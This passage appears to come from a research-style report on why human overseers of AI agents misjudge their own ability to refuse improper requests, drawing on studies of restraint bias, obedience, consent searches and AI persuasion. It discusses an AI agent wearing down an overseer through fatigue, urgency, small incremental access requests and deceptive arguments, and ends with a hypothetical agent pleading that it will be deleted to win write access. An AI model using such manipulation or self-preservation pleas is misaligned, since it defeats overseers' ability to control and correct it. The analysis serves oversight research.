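A mistaken forecast made while calm can also lead people into situations they would do better to avoid. *The Restraint Bias* (Nordgren, van Harreveld and van der Pligt, 2009) reports four studies of people's beliefs about their ability to control impulses such as hunger, craving and sexual arousal. People overestimated this ability, and those with inflated beliefs exposed themselves to more temptation.

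In one of the experiments, smokers took a supposed test of self-control and then chose how hard a temptation to face, with more money offered for harder ones. For instance, they could leave a cigarette on the desk or hold it in their hand. Smokers who had been told they had good self-control chose harder temptations and gave in more often. Because the experimenters supplied this feedback, the difference in behaviour seems to come from the belief rather than from a trait that confident smokers already shared.

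Another of the studies followed 55 people from a stop-smoking programme who had not smoked for at least three weeks. The Psychologist reports that those who claimed more control over their impulses said they were making less effort to avoid temptations such as the company of other smokers. Four months later, they were more likely to have relapsed. A within-person study like this can measure discrimination, and here greater confidence predicted a worse outcome. However, the sample was small, and both results come from a single research team.

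The ex-smokers could choose whom to spend time with. An overseer must handle the requests she receives, but she can still affect how much pressure she faces. After refusing once, she can close the conversation or read the agent's next argument. Near the end of a long shift, she can hand a difficult request to a colleague or decide it alone. An overseer who is certain she will hold firm has less reason to choose the safer option. If she is like the smokers, her confidence could increase the number of attempts she has to resist.

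### Which states and which decisions

When Nordgren wrote his 2007 thesis, he knew of only one published study that had found the hot-cold empathy gap outside bodily drives, and it concerned the fear of embarrassment. Researchers have since found more examples. Kang and Camerer, in *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap*, found that people paid more to avoid eating disgusting food when the choice was real than when it was hypothetical. This result is valuable because it includes actual payments, whereas many studies in this field record only what people say. In a study of thirst that Van Boven and colleagues describe, people at a gym imagined being lost in the woods without food or water. Before exercising, 61% thought that thirst would bother them more than hunger, and after exercising 92% did. The study shows that a present feeling changes people's forecasts, but it did not test which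 forecast was right.

The effect appears across a wider range of states than of decisions. Arousal did not make Imhoff and Schmidt's participants more uninhibited in general, and in *Arousal and Economic Decision Making*, Jahedi, Deck and Ariely (2016) found that it had little effect on choices about money. They showed 144 men either sexual or neutral images before each of 80 short tasks, and paid each man according to his answer on one of them. The type of image made no difference to arithmetic, patience, gambles over losses or the choice of snacks. Men who saw sexual images were somewhat more likely to take the option with the higher average payoff in gambles over gains (61% against 51%), and less accurate at estimating a quantity after seeing an irrelevant number (39% against 44%). Both differences were of borderline statistical significance, and with seven kinds of task, chance could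 account for them.

This pattern fits Loewenstein's theory that a feeling mainly increases the appeal of whatever would relieve or satisfy it, so sexual desire should affect the decision to stop for a condom much more than it affects arithmetic or betting. Under this theory, a feeling's effect on an overseer depends on whether approving the request would bring relief. A tired engineer who can go home as soon as she approves has a reason to yield that she did not have in the morning. If refusing were the quicker way to finish, the same tiredness would make her more likely to refuse.

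Fatigue has the most direct support of the states an overseer is likely to be in. Besides the work on memory, Van Boven and colleagues describe experiments in which people judged whether sleep deprivation, cold and isolation are torture when interrogators use them. People who were slightly tired, cold or excluded themselves were more likely to call the matching technique torture. A rested manager who decides how long an approval shift should last is therefore likely to underestimate how hard its final hours are. Professional adversaries already exploit tiredness. Loewenstein reports that lawyers save damaging questions until a witness begins to tire, when some people will make concessions just to end the session. This is an observation of practice, not an experiment, but it is closer to an overseer's position than smoking is, because someone is deliberately waiting for the other person's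 resistance to weaken.

The effect of fear is harder to predict, because fear makes people want to escape and there may be more than one thing to escape from. An overseer who fears that the agent will destroy customer data has a reason to refuse. If she is more afraid of an outage that the agent says it can prevent, approval looks like the way to avoid it. An adversary who describes the situation to her can partly control which she fears more.

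A deadline can bring on fear and make fatigue worse, although urgency is not itself a visceral state. Urgency may help an adversary mainly by controlling when the overseer decides. Loewenstein notes that high-pressure sellers and confidence tricksters insist on immediate action, presumably because they know that strong feelings fade. A customer who goes home to think it over will decide in a different state, and so would an overseer who could leave the request until morning. If the agent says that the database will fail within ten minutes, she has to decide before the feeling can pass.

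## How social pressure and authority defeat expected refusals

Much of the pressure on an overseer comes from other people. An engineer who turns down an agent's request may have to face the manager who promised the release or the colleague who set up the agent. When researchers have staged similar situations, people's predictions of their own behavior have been far less accurate than their predictions of whether they will vote or finish a project.

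### Handing over an unlocked phone

*The Voluntariness of Voluntary Consent* (Sommers and Bohns, 2019) tested how readily people agree to an intrusive search. An experimenter asked 103 American undergraduates, one at a time, to unlock their phones and hand them over so the experimenter could take them out of the room "to check for some things". All but three complied. Another 100 students in the same laboratory imagined the experimenter making this request, and only 28% said they would agree.

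The experimenters were undergraduates in ordinary clothes who asked once and made no threats. Even so, 56 students handed over their phones without hesitating, and fewer than ten asked what the search was for. The students who had faced the request rated how free they felt to refuse at an average of 3.3 on a seven-point scale, while the forecasters expected to feel freer, averaging 4.1.

A second experiment tested whether students complied because they did not realise they could refuse. The experimenter told half of them that they had the right to refuse and would lose nothing by it. Most understood this, but 83% still handed over an unlocked phone, compared with 90% of those who were not told. With only about 50 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect. Only 30% of the forecasters who read the same notice expected to comply, so they still greatly underestimated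 compliance. The condition with the notice comes closest to an overseer's position, because she also knows that she is entitled to refuse.

Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Consent searches and underestimation of compliance*, asked people for permission to read the search history on their phones. Of those who only predicted their response, 27% said they would agree, but 92% of those actually asked did. The gap also appeared with bag searches and in a more representative sample, and it persisted when the researchers paid people for accurate predictions. Over six months in 2006, police in Los Angeles asked 16,228 drivers for permission to search their cars, and all but three agreed. When Sommers and Bohns offered members of the public a bonus for guessing what share had agreed, the average guess was 65%.

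### Why it is hard to refuse someone in person

Refusing a direct request implies that the request is improper or that the requester can't be trusted. Sommers and Bohns suggest that many people comply to avoid giving offence and embarrassing both sides. Someone who only imagines the request can judge it on its merits because she has nobody to offend.

Deference to authority may also contribute, but people comply even with requesters who have little authority. In earlier work by Bohns and her colleagues, participants approached more than 14,000 strangers with requests, including one to vandalise a library book. The strangers found it harder to say no than people had anticipated. They complied less often when a request came by email or on a flyer.

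Some people may not think about what they are agreeing to. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, a stranger asked people waiting for a photocopier to let him go first. They agreed as readily when he said he had to make copies, which explained nothing, as when he said he was in a rush. The phone experimenters gave a reason that explained almost as little.

If embarrassment is the main cause, the engineer should find it easier to refuse a written request from an agent than one from a manager standing at her desk. But none of these experiments involved requests from software, and an agent can remind her in its message that the manager is waiting.

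### People who expected to object

Woodzicka and LaFrance (2001), in *Real Versus Imagined Gender Harassment*, asked 197 women aged 18 to 21 to imagine a job interview in which a man asked them three sexually harassing questions, such as whether people found them desirable. 68% said they would refuse to answer at least one, and 28% said they would walk out or rudely confront him. The researchers then advertised a research assistant's job and had male interviewers ask 25 applicants the same questions. Every applicant answered all three. Nine politely asked why the interviewer wanted to know, but most of those nine waited until the end of the interview, and nobody left or reported the interviewer.

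The women who imagined the interview also misjudged how it would feel. Of these women, 27% expected to be angry and 2% expected to be afraid, whereas 16% of the real applicants reported anger and 40% reported some fear. Applicants who were more afraid were less likely to challenge the interviewer (a correlation of −0.40), while anger made almost no difference. These correlations are imprecise because there were only 25 applicants. An overseer who feels indignant at the thought of an improper request may likewise take her indignation as a sign that she would refuse it.

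*People overestimate their reactions to racism* (Yong, 2009) describes an experiment by Kerry Kawakami and colleagues with 120 volunteers, none of them black. Half sat in a room with two actors, one black and one white. The black actor bumped the white actor's knee on his way out, and in some sessions the white actor then made a racist remark. Each of these volunteers later chose one of the two actors as a partner for a word task. The other volunteers heard the scene described, and between 10% and 20% of them predicted they would choose the white actor, but 63% of those in the room did.

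Nobody in Kawakami's experiment had to refuse a request or confront anyone, and the remark upset the people who heard it much less than forecasters expected. They may have been indifferent to it, in which case there was no urge to object for social pressure to overcome. The experiment is better evidence that people misjudge their reactions than that they give in to pressure. A later review by Kawakami, Karmali and Vaccarino (2019), in *Confronting intergroup bias*, concludes that people often overestimate how much acts of prejudice will affect them.

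An experiment by Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul Van Lange (2012) is closer to an overseer's work because it gave people a formal way to object. An experimenter in Amsterdam told students about a planned study of sensory deprivation, which had badly distressed earlier participants. He asked them to write a message recommending the study to other students without mentioning the harm. The room had forms for reporting the study to an ethics committee and a mailbox for returning them, and the experimenter left the students alone to decide.

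Of the 149 students who faced this choice, 77% wrote the message, 14% refused and 9% reported the study. When the researchers described the situation to 138 other students, 4% said they would obey and nearly two-thirds said they would report it. An organisation therefore can't assume that its overseers will use the channel it gives them for raising concerns, even if they sincerely say they would.

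### Milgram's experiments and the disputes about them

The best-known case of unexpected obedience is Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale in the early 1960s. An experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room an electric shock each time he made a mistake in a memory test. The shocks rose in steps of 15 volts to a maximum of 450. The shocks were fake, and the man was working for Milgram. In the version Milgram published in 1963, 26 of 40 men (65%) continued to the maximum. When he described the procedure to 110 psychiatrists, students and other adults and asked what they would do, all of them said they would stop before the end.

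The small steps between shocks may partly explain the obedience. Someone who has just given a 300-volt shock has no new reason to stop at 315, and stopping there would suggest that he should have stopped earlier. In versions where volunteers could hear the man protesting, they were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when he first demanded to be let out. People seem to find it easier to stop when one step stands out from the others. An agent that asks for slightly wider access each time gives an overseer few requests that stand out in this way.

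The psychologist John Sabini and his colleagues argue that embarrassment also mattered, because stopping meant telling the experimenter to his face that he was doing wrong. When the experimenter gave his instructions by telephone, only about a fifth of volunteers continued to the end.

The psychologist Gina Perry, who studied the recordings and records, found that the experimenter often went well beyond his script to keep people from stopping. She also found that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. In a later analysis, she and her colleagues reported that in 18 of 23 variations, volunteers who fully believed they were causing pain gave weaker shocks on average than those who did not. These doubts weaken the comparison with the forecasts, because forecasters may have imagined actually hurting a man, while some volunteers suspected a trick.

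Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher accept that most of Milgram's volunteers kept giving shocks, but dispute the reason. They argue that the volunteers identified with the experimenter's scientific aims and thought they were contributing to something worthwhile. One piece of evidence is that the experimenter's most direct order, telling volunteers they had no other choice and must go on, worked badly. If Haslam and Reicher are right, an overseer may resist a blunt command to approve a fix but give way to someone who says that customers urgently need it. She would have misjudged herself whichever explanation is correct, but training her to defy orders would not prepare her for an appeal to a shared purpose.

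Later experiments suggest that the obedience Milgram found was not limited to his time and place. In a study published in 2009, Jerry Burger repeated the procedure in California but stopped it at 150 volts for ethical reasons. In the basic version, 70% of participants were ready to go further, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's equivalent. Dariusz Doliński, Tomasz Grzyb and colleagues reported in 2017 that 72 of 80 participants in Poland (90%) pressed all ten switches, the last marked 150 volts. Neither experiment shows how many participants would have continued to 450 volts or settles whether they believed the shocks were real.

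### Predicted and observed rates

The table gives the share of people who gave way in each study, with forecasts that people made about themselves.

| Research | What counted as giving way | Who predicted | Predicted | Who acted | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Milgram | Giving the strongest shock | 110 adults | 0% | 40 men | 65% |
| Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange | Writing the misleading message | 138 students | 4% | 149 students | 77% |
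| Woodzicka and LaFrance | Answering every harassing question | 197 young women | 32% | 25 job applicants | 100% |
| Kawakami, as reported by Yong | Choosing the white actor as a partner | About 60 volunteers | 10–20% | About 60 volunteers | 63% |
| Sommers and Bohns | Handing over an unlocked phone | 100 students | 28% | 103 students | 97% |
| Sommers and Bohns | The same, after a notice of the right to refuse | 46 students | 30% | 53 students | 83% |

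The level error is more than 40 points in every row. These between-group studies cannot measure discrimination, but their totals limit how often a prediction of refusal could have been right. Among the Amsterdam students, 96% of forecasters said they would refuse, and 23% of those who faced the request did. If the second group would have made the same predictions as the first, at most 23 of every 96 predictions of refusal would have come true, even if everyone who refused had predicted it. The same calculation for the first phone experiment gives at most about one in 25.

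Forecasters also greatly underestimated how many other people would comply, even though people usually predict others' behaviour better than their own. In the two phone experiments, 14% and 27% of forecasters who had heard no notice thought a reasonable person would comply, whereas 97% and 90% of students complied. The 14 psychology students Milgram asked estimated, on average, that about 1% of people would go to the last switch. If an organisation asked its overseers how many of their colleagues would give in to a superior, their answers might therefore be almost as wrong as their predictions about themselves.

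### The illusion of courage

Embarrassment can also stop people from doing things they had agreed to do. In *The Illusion of Courage in Self-Predictions* (2012), Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues offered 30 students $2 to tell their class a funny story five days later, and ten accepted. When asked again on the day, only four went ahead. In a second experiment, students listened to a James Brown song and considered a real or imagined offer of $2 to dance to it alone in front of the class. Of those who imagined the offer, 33% said they would dance, but only 3% of those who received it agreed to.

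The researchers attribute this to the hot-cold empathy gap, in which people imagining a performance do not feel the anxiety of being about to give one. If so, making people anxious beforehand should lower their forecasts. Another 31 students decided whether to tell the funny story just after watching an unrelated, frightening clip from *The Shining*, and only two agreed. In the dancing experiment, 12% of students who had just seen an unrelated frightening or infuriating clip predicted that they would dance, much closer to the true rate.

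Fear seems to make people less willing to embarrass themselves, rather than less willing to do anything at all. In a follow-up, the frightening clip reduced the share of students who said they would dance for $5 from 28% to 12%, a difference of borderline significance. It barely affected willingness to transcribe interviews for the same money (50% without the clip and 45% with it). Exercise, which reduces anxiety, had the opposite effect. Of people leaving a gym, 79% said they would dance, compared with 50% of those on their way in, although the researchers did not test whether any of them would.

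An employer might therefore get a more realistic forecast from an overseer who is already under some strain than from a relaxed one. That could reduce the level error, but these experiments do not show that it would help identify who will hold out.

People also expect others to be braver than themselves. In a related experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, people who faced a real offer of $5 to dance estimated that 31% of the others would accept, but only 8% did. An overseer who keeps quiet about a doubtful approval may wrongly assume that a colleague would have spoken up about a real problem.

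One of Steven Sherman's experiments seems to contradict the illusion of courage, because people underestimated how willing they would be to sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" over the telephone. Van Boven and colleagues point out that Sherman's participants were asked to sing as an unpaid favour to the caller, without a visible audience. Perhaps people underestimated whichever social pressure was stronger, which for the dancers was having an audience and for the singers was the awkwardness of refusing the caller. An overseer may feel both pressures, since refusing can mean turning down a colleague in front of a team.

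### How far the comparisons can be trusted

In every study in the table, the forecasters and the actors were different people, and sometimes the two groups differed in important ways. Woodzicka and LaFrance's forecasters had not applied for a job, so they had nothing to lose by walking out. The phone experiments are stronger because Sommers and Bohns assigned students to the two groups at random. Both groups also had similar beliefs about what would happen if they refused, so those beliefs do not explain the gap between forecasts and behavior.

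Forecasters might do better with more detail than a written description gives. Kawakami tested this by showing some volunteers a film of the scene from the participant's viewpoint. Yong reports that 17% of them said they would choose the white actor, while 73% of people in the room chose him. The Yale Alumni Magazine puts the figure for those in the room at 71% and adds that participants who were not white chose him as often as white participants did. The film showed forecasters what would happen but did not put them in the room with the two men, and a training video about manipulation might have the same limitation.

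Forecasters may also have given the answer that made them look good. But people in the real situations had the same reason to behave well, and in the later search experiments, paying forecasters for accuracy did not eliminate the gap between predicted and actual behavior.

It is less certain that the results apply to people whose job is to refuse. Most participants were students who had come to help with research or wanted something from the person in front of them, and the forecasters were giving a first reaction to a situation they had probably never considered. Some compliance was also reasonable, since a student who trusts a university laboratory with her phone for a few seconds has not necessarily given in to pressure. An overseer has a rule and knows in advance that people will ask her to break it, which may well make her refuse more often than the students did. But the notice in the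 phone experiment suggests that merely knowing she is allowed to refuse will not make much difference.

### Who refuses

A minority refused in most of these experiments, and its size varied greatly with the situation. Only three of 103 students kept their phones in the first phone experiment, whereas 14 of Milgram's 40 men stopped before the last switch. In *Defying unjust authority* (Bocchiaro and Zimbardo, 2010), an experimenter told people to make increasingly hostile comments to someone who was failing at a task, and 70% refused at some point. The digital-rights group EFF cites records of Illinois traffic stops from 2015 to 2018 in which about 15% of white drivers and 12% of minority drivers refused a search, far more than in Los Angeles.

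Researchers have had little success in identifying these people in advance. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange compared students who obeyed, refused or reported the study and found no significant differences in personality or background. Burger found some evidence that concern for others and a desire for control affected how people responded, but this did not provide a test that employers could use to choose overseers. Chicago Booth Review's *Whistle-Blowers Act out of a Sense of Morality* describes surveys that linked whistleblowing to concern for others and to loyalty. Participants were poor at predicting how much these would matter and expected organisational factors to matter more. The surveys offer only weak guidance for selection because they did not measure people's traits first and then track who spoke up.

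The experiment with the funny story did follow individuals, and their forecasts predicted fairly well who would perform. In the group that saw no film beforehand, ten students agreed in advance to stand up in front of the class and 20 declined. Four of the ten performed, and none of the 20 did. The correlation between the first answer and the act was about 0.55, though it rests on only four performers. The students who declined could keep to their answer by staying in their seats. An overseer who has promised to refuse is more like the ten who agreed to perform, six of whom backed out.

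## How AI systems change the minds of people who expect to resist argument

An overseer who gives in to tiredness or embarrassment may still believe she should have refused. An argument can instead convince her that approving the request is right.

Most people believe that manipulation works on others but not on themselves, which psychologists call the illusion of invulnerability. Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues (2002), in *Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability*, taught students to distinguish advertisements that rely on a real expert from those that falsely present someone as an expert. In one experiment, the researchers told some students that deceptive advertisements could fool them too. Other students first rated how convincing they found such an advertisement, and the researchers then pointed out that it had just fooled them. Only the students who had seen themselves fooled became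 better at resisting deceptive advertisements.

A general warning about skilled persuaders may therefore do little to help an overseer. She may also underestimate how persuasive an AI system can be, because unlike an advertisement, it can answer her objections.

### Changing people's opinions

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader, using 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it with a partner who argued for it, and rated it again. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told participants whether their partner was human. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

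The table shows how far each group of human persuaders moved opinions relative to the comparison group, and how much further the AI moved them.

| Human persuaders | Experience or preparation | Shift (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None required | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 selected members of the public | Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Typically about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
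| 56 elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better in major international competitions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight hours studying and practising against the AI | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters chose the topics, researched them for about eight hours on paid time and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. No individual persuader had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, and it then did about as well as the coached debaters.

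An average shift of 13 points is modest, and many people kept their opinion. But among those who had opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. People were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they felt that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate (a correlation of 0.05). This gives the engineer a reason to doubt that she can tell when an agent's explanation is untrue.

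The fourth experiment measured charitable donations. Each person received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with either an AI or a canvasser from a firm that used to raise money for that charity. Compared with a conversation about something else, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. The result shows that the AI's advantage extends beyond answers on a questionnaire, although giving a few pence to a respected charity is easy to agree to.

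An AI can also persuade people of false claims. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and had an AI argue either for it or against it. In their first study, which used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.6 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The ordinary version of GPT-4o had similar effects. People who heard the case for the theory thought the AI's arguments were stronger and found it more collaborative than people who heard the case against it did, and their trust in AI increased more.

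Several measures limited the damage in the same experiments. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, belief fell below its starting level. Instructing the model to use only accurate arguments made it about two-thirds less effective at promoting conspiracies, and a newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote them. Correcting a false belief is less useful once an overseer has acted on it, for example by letting an agent delete data.

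### Talking people out of right answers

Policy questions often have no answer that can be marked correct, so a person who changes her opinion on one may have learned something. Judging an agent's request is often more like answering a factual question, such as whether a task needs write access to the database.

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-choice questions and said how sure they were of each answer. One question was whether the Earth would be smoother than a billiard ball if shrunk to the same size. People then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually an AI, which argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned to it.

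In the third of the four experiments, the last question was one that the student had answered correctly and felt surest about, with an average confidence of 95%. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Among students who had received no feedback on the four earlier questions, it talked 48% out of their correct answer if it had been wrong about all four, and 38% if it had been right about all four, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Based on how unsure the students were, the researchers estimated that only about 3% would have switched by chance.

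The conversation itself had a large effect. When the AI stated the wrong answer without giving reasons, 16% to 19% of students without feedback adopted it. Students who learned after each question that the AI had been wrong resisted much better, though 21% of them still gave up the right answer at the end. In an earlier experiment, the last question was one the students were unsure about, and on that question the AI changed the answers of nearly nine in ten who had no feedback.

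Students often noticed that something was wrong but still trusted or followed the AI. Those without feedback accepted false claims less often than true ones on the early questions, but then trusted an adviser that had been wrong every time as readily as one that had been right. Feedback did not make students cautious enough. In the first experiment, students who had watched the AI get four answers wrong rated its reliability 2.5 out of 7, but followed it 61% of the time on a last question they were unsure about. They also could not tell whether it was making honest mistakes or following instructions to mislead them. An overseer might likewise decide that an agent is unreliable and still act on its explanation later that day.

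The students had little reason to try hard, because they received course credit whatever they answered and a wrong answer about billiard balls would harm nobody. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that people might do better when more is at stake.

### Who resists

Expert overseers may be no better than others at resisting persuasion. In the first three experiments by Jones and colleagues, students who rated their own expertise in physics, logic or probability more highly gave more accurate and more confident answers, but they were no harder to persuade. Only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", however, so the result is weak evidence about an engineer with ten years' experience of the database in question. She may know facts that immediately expose a false claim, but she also risks relying on her general competence when the agent raises a matter she knows less well.

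Need for cognition, the psychologists' term for a disposition to engage in effortful thinking, did predict resistance. Students who scored one standard deviation higher on it were about four percentage points less likely to be persuaded. The difference is too small to identify which individuals will resist, but it makes sense, because finding the flaw in a long and fluent argument takes effort that some people are more willing to make.

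Confidence in the answer predicted resistance better. Combining the four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimated that an AI would talk 82% of people out of a correct answer they were 50% sure of, and 60% out of one they were 90% sure of. Confidence therefore helps predict who will resist, but most very confident people would still give way. Confidence was also a poor guide to who was right to begin with. Of the answers that people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong, partly because the questions were deliberately tricky.

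Being sure of a fact is different from being sure that one will resist argument. The engineer assured her colleague that she would resist, but none of these studies asked people to predict whether they would. The studies therefore can't give a level error to compare with those for unlocked phones or harassing interviewers, but they do show how often people abandon a position they held firmly a few minutes earlier.

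### People argue less with a machine

*From People to Prompts* (2026), by the marketing researcher Geoff Tomaino, describes studies in which he and a colleague found that people were less guarded when they thought they were talking to an AI. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening, with a partner who took the other side. An AI wrote all the partner's replies, but some participants believed their partner was another participant and others believed it was a chatbot. Those who thought it was a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more.

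Tomaino attributes this to a belief that arguing with an AI is pointless. Many people said that an AI can't really hold an opinion, or that its position is fixed in advance. When another person disagrees with us, we usually want to change their mind, and in trying, we rehearse the case for our own view. Someone who doesn't expect to change a chatbot's mind skips this rehearsal and considers only the chatbot's arguments.

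The belief isn't entirely accurate. In experiments by Jones and colleagues, the AI abandoned the false answer it was told to defend in 11% of the conversations where the person disagreed with that answer at the start. However, the newer of the two models they used never conceded.

An overseer can refuse without persuading the agent, which helps if she refuses quickly. Tomaino's result suggests that if she reads on without forming her own objections, she will be more open to the agent's case than to the same case from a colleague. But the exercise question was trivial, and people may argue harder with a machine when their job is to check it.

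### Warnings and labels

An easy remedy would be to tell people what the AI is trying to do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* with 2,012 regular e-book readers, who each chose a book to receive. The researchers had secretly picked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored, so a person choosing at random would take a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

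| How people chose a book | Chose a sponsored book | Correctly identified promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page listing sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot showing sponsored books first, in neutral words | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot promoting them | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot promoting them, with a warning and labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot promoting them and hiding that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

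The last column is an accuracy score, in which anyone who noticed no bias counts as zero.

People were warned in advance that the chatbot would promote some products, and each of those products then carried a "Sponsored" label. 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, and the drop from 61.2% could be due to chance. With about 400 people in each group, the study could have missed a modest benefit. The accuracy score rose only to 35.1%, so many people apparently saw the labels without connecting them to the advice they were getting.

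Telling people about the sponsorship afterwards also made little difference. People could swap their book for a dollar, and roughly a third kept the book. After the researchers explained the experiment and named the sponsored titles, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points in the groups that had talked to a chatbot promoting those titles. Ignoring this information may have been sensible, because the sponsored books were chosen at random and so were no worse than the others. Overseers might take a similar warning more seriously, since they could lose a great deal by ignoring it.

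Other research suggests that the content of the warning matters. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports an experiment in which some people learned that a campaign's chatbot was meant to persuade them. They changed their minds less, produced more counterarguments and rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale. Telling people only that they were talking to an AI did not have these effects. Participants had to stay for at least two rounds of conversation, so the experiment could not show how many would have left once warned.

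That fits Tomaino's finding, because people seem to argue less when they know their partner is an AI, but more when they know it has an agenda. It fits less well with the book experiment, where people knew the chatbot would promote products and mostly went along. Perhaps people defend their political opinions against a campaign more readily than they defend a choice of book they have not yet made.

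Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, cite two studies in which labels that only identify a message as AI-generated did not reliably reduce its influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues describe the evidence for any protective effect as weak. Such a label would tell an overseer nothing new, because she already knows that the request comes from an AI, and a permission prompt makes it plain that the agent is seeking her approval. She still doesn't know whether the agent's reasons are honest.

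### Training people to resist

Fan and colleagues tried teaching instead. About half of their final sample of 274 American adults took LLMimic, an interactive tutorial in which the learner plays a language model going through the stages of its training. The tutorial included examples of persuasive and manipulative text. The other participants watched a video about the history of AI. An AI then tried to get each person to donate to a charity, hand over money for no particular cause, or book a hotel it was featuring.

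The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower for people who had taken the tutorial. If half of an untrained group would give in, about 37% of a trained group would. But the data are compatible with a reduction in the odds of anywhere from 4% to 65%. Participants also faced the persuasion right after the tutorial, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit would last until an overseer's next difficult request, which might be months away.

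As in the experiments on reasoning questions, people who rated their own expertise in AI highly were not significantly harder to persuade. Those who reported more experience with persuasion were somewhat easier to persuade. Trust in AI fell by a similar amount in both groups, so the tutorial does not seem to have worked by making people more suspicious of AI in general.

Practice may prepare people to resist arguments better than explanation does. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026) applies to AI the psychologist William McGuire's 1961 proposal that people who have met a weakened version of an argument are better prepared for the full one. The paper cites a 2010 meta-analysis which found that this preparation also protects people against arguments that the training never mentioned. It also cites a game in which players produce misinformation and learn to resist it better than people who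 only read about it. The paper argues for this approach but does not test it on people dealing with an AI.

The students whom Sagarin and colleagues fooled had that sort of practice, and they were also shocked to find that they had failed. An overseer might learn more from a rehearsal in which an AI talks her into a bad approval than from a lecture on manipulation. But the AI would have to fool her at least once, and an overseer who passes may become more confident than she was before.

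### From the laboratory to an approval decision

The political communication researcher Felix Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, accepts that AI systems persuade people in experiments but doubts that this will matter as much elsewhere as some fear. He cites a study of more than 42,000 people in Britain, in which conversations with AI moved political attitudes by about 10 points out of 100. He thinks that getting people's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Researchers pay participants to read what a chatbot writes, but most voters would stop reading.

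Later evidence from Hackenburg and colleagues supports him on how long the effects last. When they contacted participants again 5 to 10 months after the policy conversations, the AI's effect among those who replied had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The researchers detected no effect on donations after about four and a half months.

These obstacles protect an overseer much less than they protect a voter. Her job is to read what the agent sends, so it has her attention whenever it asks for something. It also needs to change her mind only briefly. If she believes for two minutes that the request is legitimate and clicks "approve", the agent already has its access by the time she has doubts the next morning.

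In other respects the overseer is better placed than the people in these experiments, because she has a duty to refuse certain requests. Most participants had no such reason to hold out. A citizen may change her opinion of a policy whenever she likes, a student who gets a puzzle wrong has only made a mistake, and a reader who picks a sponsored book has done nothing wrong. None of the experiments gave people a rule to keep and then had an AI try to talk them out of it, so the 48% who abandoned a correct answer can't be used to estimate how many overseers would approve an improper request.

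The closest case is the AI in Fan and colleagues' study that asked for money without offering any cause. People's odds of paying it were about 85% lower than their odds of paying the charity, so they could evidently tell a bad request from a good one when the difference was that obvious. An adversary would try to make it less obvious. Simon distinguishes persuasion, which offers reasons that a person can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgment by deceiving them. The AI systems that defended wrong answers and conspiracy theories were often manipulating people in this sense, and their targets mostly did not notice.

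How much protection a rule gives depends on how it is written. Suppose a rule forbids the engineer from ever granting write access to the live customer database during working hours. She can look at the clock and refuse, however good the agent's argument is, and she could approve the request only by knowingly breaking the rule. But she told her colleague she would refuse access the task did not need. To apply that rule, she has to judge what the task needs, and the agent may know more about that than she does. If it persuades her that the failing test can't be fixed any other way, she will approve the request and believe she has kept her word.

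## How emotional appeals and attachment affect decisions about an AI

An agent can also seek approval without disputing anything the engineer believes. Suppose that after two refusals it writes that its developers will delete it if the test fails again, and that she is the only person who has ever been kind to it. Neither claim affects whether the task needs write access to the customer database. She may still believe that it doesn't and that her rule is a good one, but refusing now feels cruel.

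Unlike an argument, an emotional appeal mainly changes how refusing feels, so an overseer can break a rule she still endorses. The two overlap because a plea usually contains a claim, such as that the AI is afraid, and she may come to believe it.

The formula for projection bias shows why she might not predict this. Suppose that approving an improper request is always worth −10 to her, and that refusing is worth 0 when she is calm and −12 after a plea. If α is 0.5, she predicts while calm that refusing after a plea will be worth 0.5 × (−12) + 0.5 × 0 = −6. That is better than −10, so she expects to refuse. When the plea comes, refusing is worth −12 and approving is still worth −10, so she approves the request.

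### Robots that asked to stay on

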